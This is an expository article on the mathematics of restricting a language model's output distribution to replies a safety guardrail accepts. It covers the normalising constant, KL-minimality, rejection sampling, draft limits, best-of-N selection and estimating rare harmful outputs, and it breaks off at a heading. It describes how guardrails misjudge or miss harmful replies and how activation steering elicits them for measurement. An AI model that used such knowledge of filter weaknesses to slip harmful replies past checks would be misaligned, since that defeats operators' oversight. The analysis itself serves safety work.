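# Restricting a language model's outputs to those a guardrail accepts

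## The model, the guardrail and the restricted distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every text it might produce in reply to a prompt. Companies that deploy such models often pair them with a guardrail, a separate classifier that accepts or rejects each reply. The restricted distribution is the model's distribution with the probability of every rejected text set to zero and the remaining probabilities multiplied by a common factor so that they again sum to one.

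This is ordinary conditional probability. A fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we know the roll is even, the faces 2, 4 and 6 each have a probability of 1/3 and the odd faces have a probability of 0. Here the language model corresponds to the die, and acceptance by the guardrail corresponds to rolling an even number. The difficulty is that nobody can list all the texts a model might produce. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) states the same construction for any set of allowed token sequences, such as texts in a required format, so acceptance need not mean harmlessness.

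### How a model assigns a probability to a whole output

In this section, x is the prompt and y is the output. Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the distribution of each token depends on the prompt and on the text so far, called the prefix. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) describes this process. The network takes the prompt and prefix and returns a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. The sampler draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix, and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

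The system applies a sampling temperature T by dividing every logit by T before the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. They are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2. Changing the temperature therefore changes the model's distribution and anything built on it. Sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens do the same. Kim and colleagues avoided such rules in one of their experiments because they wanted samples from the model's undistorted distribution. In what follows, p(y|x) is the distribution the system actually samples from, including the effects of temperature and any cut-offs.

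The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) gives the formula, which with the prompt added reads

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(end|x, y)

The last factor is the probability that the text stops where it does. Without it, the product would also include the probability of every longer reply that begins with the same tokens. If a three-token reply has next-token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model then stops with probability 0.5, the reply has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18.

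Real replies are much less probable than that. A reply of two hundred tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. No single long text carries a noticeable share of the distribution, so the quantities that matter in practice are total probabilities over large sets of texts. Computing p(y|x) for a given text and drawing a text at random are both easy, but adding up the probabilities of all the texts that share some property is usually infeasible.

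### From a safety score to a verdict

The guardrail is a function G(x,y) that equals 1 when the classifier accepts output y for prompt x, and 0 when it rejects it. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), by Kuamr, Birur and colleagues at the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, describes deployed filters in much the same way, as a two-valued policy that acts after generation and is separate from the model.

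Most classifiers compute a score first and reach the verdict by comparing the score with a threshold. Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail that is itself a language model, answers "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and *TWGuard* (2026) takes the probability of that token as the score. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, write out the calculation for their own guardrail, which works on the same principle. With z for a logit,

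p_unsafe = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

and the verdict is "unsafe" whenever p_unsafe reaches a threshold τ. They offer 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as settings. A reply with logits of 1.4 for "safe" and 1.0 for "unsafe" scores 0.40, so the guardrail rejects it at the first setting and accepts it at the other two. The threshold is thus part of the definition of G. Each choice of τ picks out a different feasible set, the set of all outputs that the guardrail accepts for the prompt, and with it a different restricted distribution.

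A guardrail can also score a whole output by combining scores for its parts. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) focus more on false claims than on harm. They score each claim in a reply for the likelihood that it is correct given the claims before it, multiply the scores, and accept the reply if the product reaches τ. If a reply has three claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is about 0.77, so the reply is accepted when τ is 0.75 but rejected when τ is 0.8. Under this rule, a long reply needs higher scores per claim than a short one.

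An operator can choose τ freely only if the guardrail's scores spread out between 0 and 1, and some guardrails' scores do not. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guardrail that only outputs a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. In the reasoning guardrail, 99.8 percent of the scores were at zero or one. Operators usually tolerate only a small rate of false rejections of harmless outputs. When the experimenters capped that rate at one percent, the reasoning guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful texts it catches. Such a guardrail still has a function G, but its operator has little control over where the boundary lies.

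A guardrail with only two values also cannot represent cases on which people disagree. In building *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a safety test for Southeast Asian languages, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found that their annotators disagreed more often about cultural matters than about generic ones. Some found criticism of the Thai royal family acceptable, for example, and others did not. The benchmark has a third label, "sensitive", for such texts. The guardrails tested had only two labels, so Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful when scoring them. Any 0/1 guardrail contains decisions of this kind, and these carry over to p_G.

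### Verdicts on unfinished text

G takes a complete output as its argument. Many systems also run a classifier on prefixes during generation so they can stop early, but the verdict on a prefix can differ from the verdict on the finished text. A reply may open with a harmless sentence about household chemicals and go on to give instructions for making a poison. Another may open with the full wording of a fraudulent email and go on to explain how to recognise the fraud. A classifier run on only the first half of each would accept the first reply and reject the second, the reverse of the correct verdicts on the full texts.

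The same prefix can lead to a safe or an unsafe response, so Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, treat the risk of a prefix as the probability that the model will continue it into a response that a judge would label unsafe. To estimate this probability, they sample 16 independent continuations of up to 512 tokens, have a judge model assess each complete response, and average the results. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the estimated risk is 0.25. They then train a guardrail to predict these averages from the model's first few next-token distributions, without sampling continuations at run time.

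This probability, the risk of a prefix, depends on the model as well as the text. The same prefix can be high-risk under one model and low-risk under another because the two would continue it differently. G, however, has the same value for a given prompt and reply, whoever wrote the reply. A classifier given only the text of the prefix cannot measure the risk directly, even if it is accurate on finished texts.

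### The definition

With these pieces in place, the restricted distribution is

p_G(y|x) = p(y|x) G(x,y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of p(y|x) G(x,y) over all outputs y.

The factor p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the output before any filtering. Multiplying it by G(x,y) leaves it unchanged for an accepted output and reduces it to zero for a rejected one. Because the probability of the rejected outputs has been removed, the results sum to Z(x), the normalising constant, instead of one. Dividing by Z(x) restores a total of one, provided that Z(x) is greater than zero. Z(x) is also the probability that a single complete draft from the model passes the guardrail. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model continued stories with unhappy openings, and the filter accepted a story only if an emotion classifier gave its last sentence a probability of "joy" above 0.98.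 About one story in 200 passed, so Z(x) was roughly 0.005, and dividing by it multiplied the probability of each accepted story by about 200.

Z depends on the prompt but not on the output, so the probabilities of all accepted outputs for a prompt increase by the same factor and their ratios don't change. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about where people first cultivated potatoes. If the sentence with "South America" is 100 times as likely as the one with "Africa" under the original model, and the guardrail accepts both, it remains exactly 100 times as likely after the restriction.

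The name comes from *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a NeurIPS 2025 paper that defines the "restricted output distribution" with this formula, leaving the prompt implicit. Elsewhere in the paper, G also stands for a graded probability that an output is safe, and the risk score is one minus that probability. The definition of p_G needs the two-valued version of G. Kim and colleagues had published the same distribution at ICLR earlier in 2025 under the name "gold model", writing a for the language model, b for the filter and g for the result. Emmenegger and colleagues describe the same distribution as a posterior, with the language model as the prior and acceptance as the evidence.

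### A two-sentence example

Suppose, for example, that every reply to some prompt has two sentences. The first is either A or B, and the model produces each with probability 0.5. The guardrail allows both A and B, so its verdict depends on the second sentence. The model writes an acceptable second sentence with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same reply, so the only randomness is in what the model writes.

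| First sentence | Verdict | Model's probability | After multiplying by G | Restricted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepted | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| A | rejected | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| B | accepted | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| B | rejected | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 0.5, so half of all drafts pass. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the two nonzero entries, so the restricted distribution assigns probability 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B.

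The model gives the two openings equal probability, and the guardrail rejects neither. Yet B is nine times as likely as the other opening under p_G, because it far more often leads to an acceptable ending. The restriction preserves the ratios between the probabilities of complete accepted replies (0.05 to 0.45 before, 0.1 to 0.9 after), but not between those of their parts. Sampling from p_G therefore means choosing the first sentence with probabilities that account for how likely an acceptable second sentence is, which an autoregressive model with a filter on its current token or sentence does not do by itself.

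### The closest distribution that complies

Many other distributions also give rejected outputs no probability. For example, a system could return the same harmless sentence to every prompt. The argument for p_G is that it changes the model the least, and making that claim exact requires a measure of change.

The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution q and the model p, KL(q‖p) is the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio q(y)/p(y), or the sum over y of q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and the direction matters here because KL(p‖q) is infinite for every q that gives rejected outputs zero probability, as long as the model gives any of them positive probability. KL(p‖q) therefore could not rank the candidates.

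Kim and colleagues prove that p_G has the smallest KL(q‖p) of all complying distributions, and the argument is short. On accepted outputs p equals Z times p_G. Substituting this into the definition gives, for every q that puts its whole probability on accepted outputs,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_G) − log Z

The second term is the same for every candidate q, and the first is zero only when q is p_G. So p_G is the unique minimizer, and its distance from the model is −log Z, which grows as acceptance becomes rarer.

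In the two-sentence example, p_G's divergence from the model is −log Z = log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Another distribution could keep the first sentence at even odds between A and B, then always supply an acceptable second sentence, in the model's own proportions. Its divergence is 1.20, even though it may look more faithful to the model because it leaves the odds of A and B unchanged. Keeping A at one half makes accepted replies that begin with A ten times as probable as they were under the model. If the distribution always opened with B instead, its divergence would be 0.80, which is much lower but still above p_G's.

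The idea is older than its use with guardrails. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), describes how to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, meet chosen requirements while staying as close as possible to the original model in KL divergence. Dymetman also co-authored the paper by Kim and colleagues. A requirement can apply to every output, for instance that it must be about sports, or to the outputs as a population, for instance that half of them should mention a female character. When all the requirements apply to every output, the solution is the model's probability times a 0/1 filter, rescaled, which is the formula for p_G. A population requirement generally needs graded weights instead of zeros and ones, so a guardrail that judges replies one at a time cannot express it.

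## The normalising constant and what makes the distribution valid

The formula for p_G divides by Z(x), the probability that one complete draft passes the guardrail. The model produces text y with probability p(y|x), and y passes only if G(x,y) = 1, so Z(x) is the sum of p(y|x) G(x,y) over all texts. p_G is a valid distribution only if Z(x) is greater than zero.

p_G is a valid distribution exactly when Z(x) > 0. If Z(x) is positive, p_G is never negative and sums to Z(x)/Z(x) = 1. If Z(x) is zero, every product p(y|x) G(x,y) is zero, because the products are non-negative and sum to zero, so the formula gives 0/0 for every text. A different constant would not help, since zeros multiplied by any number still sum to zero.

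### Acceptable texts the model cannot write

Z(x) is zero if the feasible set is empty, which happens when the guardrail rejects every possible reply to the prompt. It is also zero if the model gives zero probability to every text in the feasible set. Kang and colleagues prove a result about their sampler on the condition that the guardrail accepts at least one output. This rules out the first case but not the second, unless "output" means a text the model can produce. Kim and colleagues rule out both cases by requiring that some text have both a positive probability and a filter value of 1.

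The difference matters when a sampling rule cuts off unlikely tokens. The softmax function never returns an exact zero, so an unmodified model gives every finite text some probability. But p is the distribution the system actually samples from, and cutting off tokens sets some of its probabilities to exactly zero. Take the three tokens from the previous section, with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and suppose that every acceptable reply opens with the third. The full model has a Z of at most 0.09. A sampler that keeps only the two most likely tokens never produces the third, so its Z is zero, even though there are replies the guardrail would accept.

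When Z(x) = 0, the system has to take its reply from somewhere else, such as a fixed refusal. The formula doesn't determine this choice. When Z(x) is tiny but positive, such as 10⁻¹², the distribution is as valid as it is at 0.5, but drafting replies until one passes takes far more computation.

### Length limits and replies that never end

Most systems cap the number of tokens in a reply, so the definition of p_G has to cover drafts that hit the cap. One option is to treat the truncated draft as an output. Its probability is then the product of its token probabilities, without the final factor for stopping, which equals the total probability of all the replies that would have continued from it. The other option is to count the truncated draft as rejected, which makes p_G the model's distribution conditioned on finishing within the cap and passing the guardrail.

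Suppose 70 percent of drafts finish and pass, 10 percent finish and fail, and 20 percent are fragments cut off by the length cap. If fragments count as rejected, Z = 0.7. If the guardrail judges fragments and accepts three quarters of them, Z = 0.85, and about 18 percent of the replies that users see are fragments. Both distributions are valid but different, so a value of Z means little unless the rule for fragments is known. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, write texts of 30 tokens, and their filter accepted a text if it contained the string "amazing". About 0.23 percent passed. A higher cap would have given the word more places to appear, so Z could only have gone up.

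If text length is not capped, the probabilities of all finite texts may sum to less than one, even though the next-token probabilities sum to one at every step. This happens when the model has some chance of never stopping. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls a model tight if that chance is zero, and counts only tight models as language models.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two symbols, a and b. Until it writes b, the model at each step writes a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 or stops with probability 0.1. After the first b, it writes b forever. The only finite texts it produces are runs of a, and their probabilities add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3. The remaining 2/3 is the probability that the text never ends.

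A model can have a positive chance of stopping at every step and still have a positive chance of never stopping. In another of their examples, the chance of stopping after t tokens is 1/(eᵗ + 1), which starts at 0.5 and then falls to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05. The finite texts have a total probability of only about 0.702. A model is certain to stop if its chance of stopping after t tokens is always at least f(t), whatever those tokens are, and the sum of f(t) over all t is infinite. The values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition because their sum is infinite, even though they shrink towards zero.

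Du and colleagues also prove that every Transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) with a fixed number of layers is tight. Its internal states stay within a bounded region however long the text gets, so the probability of the end token never drops below some positive constant. However, *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) shows that, in an older family of networks, a model certain to stop can run forever once the sampler discards unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling does this by keeping only the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability. The proof for Transformers assumes that the end token keeps its softmax probability, so it doesn't apply if the sampler discards that token at every step.

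If endless drafts count as rejected, p_G is a valid distribution over finite texts whenever Z is positive, even though p sums to less than one over them. Suppose the guardrail accepts every finite text in the example with a and b. Then Z = 1/3, and p_G triples the probability of each run of a. In practice, however, a system cannot reject a draft that never finishes, and in this example two-thirds of first drafts would never finish. A token cap solves this by stopping those drafts so that the system can reject them.

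### Guardrails with random verdicts

So far G has always given the same verdict on the same reply. A guardrail that is itself a language model need not do so. If the system samples the word "safe" or "unsafe" instead of comparing its probability with a threshold, a reply with an unsafe score of 0.40 passes six times in ten. Write a(x,y) for the chance that the guardrail accepts y. A single draft is y and passes with probability p(y|x) a(x,y), so the drafts that pass have the distribution

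p_a(y|x) = p(y|x) a(x,y) / Z_a(x)

where Z_a(x) is the sum of p(y|x) a(x,y) over all texts. Kim and colleagues quote this as a standard result about rejection sampling and obtain the 0/1 filter as a special case. Validity again requires only that the constant be positive.

When the guardrail's verdict is random, a text with even a small chance of acceptance stays in the distribution. In the two-sentence example, suppose the guardrail accepts the replies it used to accept with probability 0.9 and those it used to reject with probability 0.1. The products for replies that open with A are 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 for an acceptable ending and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 for an unacceptable one. For B they are 0.405 and 0.005. The sum is 0.5, the same acceptance rate as before, so an operator watching only that rate would not notice the change. But after rescaling, one reply in ten has an ending that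 the original guardrail always rejected. If the system instead draws a verdict once per text and reuses it, the guardrail is again an ordinary 0/1 function and p_G applies.

The same formula describes the target distribution of a common training method. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues contrast p_G with KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which rewards acceptance and penalises distance from the original model. Its target multiplies each text's original probability by e^(G/β), up to normalisation, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is equivalent to using a guardrail that always passes good texts and passes bad ones with probability e^(−1/β), which is about 0.00005 at β = 0.1. Bad texts then make up 0.005 percent of the target if Z = 0.5, but about 4 percent if Z = 0.001.

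### How far the restriction moves the model

Under a 0/1 guardrail, every accepted text becomes 1/Z times as likely, so the ratios between accepted texts stay the same and no trait can become more than 1/Z times as common. If the model writes in verse with probability π, the probability of verse under p_G is at most π/Z, and it equals π/Z if the guardrail accepts all verse. At Z = 0.001, a habit that appears in one reply out of 10,000 can appear in as many as one out of ten.

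The total variation distance between p and p_G is 1 − Z. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of texts. The rejected texts have probability 1 − Z under p and zero under p_G. No other set differs by more, because going from p to p_G lowers the probability of every rejected text and of no accepted text.

The KL divergence, as the previous section showed, is −log Z.

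| Quantity | Z = 0.999 | Z = 0.5 (two-sentence example) | Z = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor on each accepted text, 1/Z | 1.001 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Total variation distance, 1 − Z | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| KL(p_G‖p), −log Z | 0.001 | 0.69 | 6.91 |

Total variation barely changes when an already small Z gets much smaller. As Z falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, total variation rises from 0.999 to 0.999999, while the KL divergence doubles.

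Total variation distance is also too coarse to single out p_G. Any distribution q that complies with the guardrail gives the feasible set probability 1, while the model gives it probability Z, so the distance between q and the model is at least 1 − Z. The distance is exactly 1 − Z for every complying q that doesn't lower the probability of any accepted text. In the two-sentence example, the distribution that keeps A and B at even odds raises the accepted A reply from 0.05 to 0.5 and the accepted B reply from 0.45 to 0.5. Its distance from the model is 0.5, the same as p_G's.

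KL divergence distinguishes between the complying distributions. In the identity from the previous section, KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_G) − log Z, the last term is the same for all of them, and the first is zero only for p_G. The first term is 0.51 for the even-odds distribution, but it can be far larger. Suppose Z = 0.001 and a system always returns one fixed reply of 200 tokens, to each of which the model gives probability 0.8 (ignoring the stopping factor). Its divergence from p is 44.6, against 6.91 for p_G.

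The opposite direction, KL(p‖q), is infinite for every complying distribution q unless Z = 1, because any rejected text y that the model can write has q(y) = 0, which makes the term p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) infinite.

### Estimating Z from drafts

Since Z is an acceptance rate, we can estimate it by generating n drafts for the prompt and taking the fraction that pass. The estimate is correct on average, with a standard error of √(Z(1 − Z)/n). For the two-sentence example, 100 drafts give Z to within about 0.05. If Z = 0.001, 100 drafts will contain no accepted text about nine times in ten.

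When Z is small, the relative error in estimating it is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of drafts that pass. An error of 10 percent takes about 100 passes, or 100,000 drafts when Z = 0.001. Kim and colleagues used about a million drafts in each of their two experiments and obtained around 2,300 and 5,000 passes, giving relative errors of about 2 and 1.4 percent.

If none of the n drafts pass, the estimate of Z is zero, but at 95 percent confidence Z could still be as high as about 3/n, or 0.003 after 1,000 failures. A single pass proves that Z is positive and p_G is valid, but Z could still be positive after any number of failures.

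For a harm guardrail on an ordinary prompt, Z is usually close to one and the hard quantity to estimate is 1 − Z. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar quantity, the probability of a harmful reply, for five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, using a judge model to label each reply. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one reply per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, the judge labelled the reply harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the same model wrote 10,000 randomly sampled drafts per request, the judge labelled at least one harmful for 74 percent of the requests. If the judge were the guardrail, Z would be below one for most of these requests, but a single draft would almost never show this.

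Ten thousand drafts per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling. The drafts come from a different distribution q, the proposal, under which the rare texts are more common, and each draft counts in proportion to how much q over- or under-produces it. For Z the estimate is

Ẑ(x) = (1/n) Σ_i G(x,y_i) p(y_i|x) / q(y_i|x), with each y_i drawn from q

If q makes a text 100 times as likely as the model does, each appearance of that text gets a weight of one hundredth. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every text that the model can. To build q for harmful replies, the experimenters pushed the model towards harmful answers by adding a vector to its internal activations. They then mixed the resulting token probabilities with the original ones, and used the original model alone after the first tokens. Both steps keep the weights from varying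 wildly.

With 1,000 drafts per request, the results agreed with the 10,000-draft estimates for most requests. Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold saving, and estimates of probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 drafts. But the comparison is least convincing for the rarest harms. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 drafts contain one harmful reply on average, so the 10,000-draft estimate is very rough.

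The best proposal for estimating Z is p_G, because every weight p/q would then equal Z and a single draft would give Z exactly. But sampling from p_G is the problem we are trying to solve.

Each prompt needs its own normalising constant, Z. If Z is 0.99 for one prompt and 0.01 for another, dividing both by the average, 0.5, would give "distributions" that sum to 1.98 and 0.02 instead of 1. Even similarly worded prompts can't be assumed to share a Z. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, with no intention of tricking the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

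Some related methods estimate something other than Z. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a rare output occurs when the inputs are random and a small model always picks the most likely token. They too found that importance sampling works better than plain sampling, but their result is a rate across inputs, so it cannot normalise p_G for any single input. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) assigns each query a probability of eliciting a behaviour and extrapolates from the queries tested to the worst ones likely to appear in deployment. An operator could use this to estimate how often Z will be very low, but not to find Z for a new prompt.

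### Why exact computation is usually out of reach

Computing Z exactly means adding up the probabilities of all accepted texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. A simple acceptance rule doesn't necessarily make the sum easier to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that finding the probability that a text of fixed length ends in "love" requires summing over nearly all possible beginnings.

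*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient shortcut for computing the normalising constant works for all models, although many other large sums have one. The proof starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a model around it. The model first writes m random bits, which assign a value to each variable. It then quickly checks whether the bits satisfy the formula. If they do, it stops immediately. Otherwise it writes one more symbol before stopping.

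Suppose the guardrail accepts a draft if and only if it has m + 1 tokens, counting the end token, and its bits satisfy the formula. Then Z is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. For the formula "v₁ or v₂", three of the four assignments work, so Z = 3/4. For a formula with hundreds of variables, computing Z exactly still means counting the satisfying assignments. This is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows an efficient method for it.

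In this construction, Z is positive exactly when the formula has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can determine whether p_G exists for every model, guardrail and prompt.

These are worst-case results about a purpose-built model, so they don't show how hard the sum is for a particular chatbot and prompt. Sampling can still estimate Z when it is large. A few hundred drafts would be enough to estimate the 3/4 in the example to within a few percentage points.

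Z is easy to compute in some cases. If the guardrail accepts exactly the replies that begin with a given phrase, Z is the probability of that phrase, which is a short product of token probabilities. Pachet and Roy also note that the sum is tractable if the model has a small fixed number of internal states and a finite-state machine can check the constraint, because a program can then total the probabilities state by state without listing the texts. Older models that predicted each word from only the last few words meet the first condition. A current language model conditions each token on the whole prefix, and a neural guardrail's decision depends on the whole reply, so neither shortcut applies.

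## Drafting complete outputs until one is accepted

Sampling from p_G doesn't require knowing Z(x). A system can draw a complete reply from the model, run the guardrail on it, and start again from the same prompt if the reply fails. This is rejection sampling, and Kim and colleagues use it as the last stage of their method. In full, the algorithm is:

1. Draw a complete output y from p(y|x).
2. If G(x,y) = 1, return y.
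3. Otherwise, discard y and go back to step 1.

To return a particular text y on draft k, the algorithm must first fail k − 1 times and then draw y and pass it. Each draft fails with probability 1 − Z, and the drafts are independent, so this happens with probability (1 − Z)ᵏ⁻¹ p(y|x) G(x,y). Adding this up over all k gives

P(return y) = p(y|x) G(x,y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y|x) G(x,y) / Z(x)

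The bracket is a geometric series, which sums to 1/Z when Z is positive. The right-hand side is the definition of p_G, so the algorithm samples from p_G exactly. If Z is zero, the algorithm never stops.

In the two-sentence example, a draft has a 0.05 probability of opening with A and passing, so the algorithm returns A with probability 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.1, and B with probability 0.9. A becomes rare because the system discards rejected drafts whole, and nine out of ten of them open with A. If the system kept the first sentence and redrafted only the second, the probability of A would stay at 0.5.

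### The cost in drafts

If the guardrail accepts each independent draft with probability Z, the chance that the first N drafts all fail is (1 − Z)ᴺ. The system needs a first draft with probability 1, a second with probability 1 − Z, a third with probability (1 − Z)², and so on. The expected number of drafts is the sum of these probabilities, which is 1/Z.

| Z | Expected drafts | No acceptance after 1 draft | After 10 | After 100 | Drafts for a 99% chance of acceptance |
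|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4,603 |

The number of drafts varies widely around its average. At Z = 0.001, half of all runs finish within 693 drafts, but 37 percent need more than 1,000.

Kim and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 0.0023 and 0.005, at which one accepted text takes about 435 and 200 drafts, respectively. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* reports acceptance rates below 1 percent in many tasks where the output must follow a strict format. It offers a variant that remains exact but avoids beginnings it has already found cannot lead to an accepted output.

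Estimating the number of drafts from an average acceptance rate over many prompts can give a figure that is far too low. If the acceptance rate Z is 0.99 for half of the prompts and 0.01 for the other half, the average rate is 0.5, which would correspond to two drafts per prompt. The actual average is about 50 drafts per prompt, and almost all of them are for the prompts with the low acceptance rate.

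The system can't show the user a draft until the guardrail has accepted all of it, so every failed draft adds to the user's wait. Generating ten drafts in parallel shortens the wait. The result is still exact if the system numbers the drafts in advance and returns the accepted draft with the lowest number. Returning whichever accepted draft finishes first is not exact, because short replies finish sooner and would be returned too often.

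### What exactness requires

The proof assumes that the drafts are independent and that every draft comes from the same distribution and faces the same guardrail.

At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so every draft is identical and redrafting is pointless. In the example, with each sentence counted as a single choice, the result depends on how the system breaks the tie between the openings. If it picks A, the most likely continuation is the unacceptable one, and the loop repeats it forever. If it picks B, it returns the same accepted reply every time. Neither outcome resembles the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 under p_G. A system that restarts its random number generator from the same seed for each draft also produces identical drafts, whatever the temperature.

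The prompt must also stay the same between drafts, or the accepted outputs may no longer follow p_G. Many systems tell the model why they rejected its last draft, so the next draft comes from p(y|x′), where x′ is the prompt with the explanation added. Suppose the model then still picks A and B equally often but writes an acceptable ending nine times in ten after either. Half of all runs succeed on the first draft, with probability 0.05 for A and 0.45 for B. The other half receive the explanation and split evenly, which adds 0.25 to each. The system therefore returns A with probability 0.30, three times its probability under p_G. An operator may still reasonably prefer this system, because it needs only 1.56 drafts on average instead of 2.

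Kim and colleagues saw this kind of distortion when they put the requirement in the prompt from the start and still filtered the results. In their experiment with "amazing", the texts that passed tended to use the word early and to stay generic. The words "restaurant" and "world" also shifted towards the beginning. In the story experiment, the accepted stories changed mood abruptly.

The proof also fails if the guardrail's threshold loosens after several failures, because the loop can then return texts that the original guardrail rejects. If the guardrail's verdicts are random, the loop samples from p_a as long as each text's chance of acceptance is the same on every draft.

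### Limited attempts and the refusal

Since nobody can let the loop run forever, a real system allows at most N drafts and then returns something else, usually a fixed refusal. The first N terms of the geometric series add up to [1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ]/Z, so the system's output has the distribution

q_N(y|x) = [1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ] p_G(y|x) + (1 − Z)ᴺ r(y)

where r(y) is 1 for the refusal and 0 for every other text. This is a mixture of p_G and the refusal. The example gives:

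| Maximum drafts N | A, accepted | B, accepted | Refusal | Expected drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.872 | 0.031 | 1.94 |
| No limit | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |

B is nine times as likely as A in every row, so the limit changes how often the user gets an answer but not the relative likelihood of A and B. Each extra draft also increases the chance that the guardrail accepts a harmful reply by mistake.

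The most common design sets N = 1, so the system refuses as soon as the guardrail rejects a reply. Each accepted text keeps the probability it had under the model, and the probability of all rejected texts moves to the refusal. The resulting distribution's total variation distance from the model is 1 − Z, the same as p_G's. Its KL divergence from the model is infinite in the example, because the model never writes the refusal itself.

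A limit on drafts changes which prompts get answers. If prompts with Z = 0.99 and Z = 0.01 are again equally common, 99 percent of the answers go to the Z = 0.99 prompts when each prompt gets one draft, and 61 percent do when each gets up to 100. Anyone who judges the system only by its answers therefore sees mostly prompts on which the guardrail rarely rejects a draft.

### Choosing the highest-scoring draft

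Best-of-N selection also writes N drafts, but it returns the one with the highest safety score, so it does not sample from p_G. If the guardrail's safety scores in the example are 0.95 for the accepted reply that opens with A, 0.8 for the accepted reply that opens with B, and 0.2 or less for the rejected ones, best-of-N returns the accepted A reply whenever it appears among the drafts. This has probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is about 0.10 for two drafts, 0.40 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Under p_G, the accepted A reply has probability 0.1 regardless of N.

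Both replies pass the guardrail, and the model is nine times as likely to produce B's, but as N grows, a small difference in score eventually determines which one is returned. The output narrows to whatever scores highest, which for a safety score might be a short, evasive reply. With a small N, best-of-N can also return a text that the guardrail rejects. In the example, two drafts both fail a quarter of the time, and the system then returns the higher-scoring one.

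Selecting drafts by the 0/1 verdict instead of the score, and breaking ties at random, fixes the first problem. Every accepted draft then has the same chance of selection, so the system samples from p_G whenever at least one draft passes. If the system also refuses when no draft passes, its output distribution is q_N. An operator might want to rank by score anyway, for example if the scores reflect real differences in risk among accepted replies, but ranking doesn't preserve the relative probabilities the model assigns to those replies.

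### A deployed classifier system

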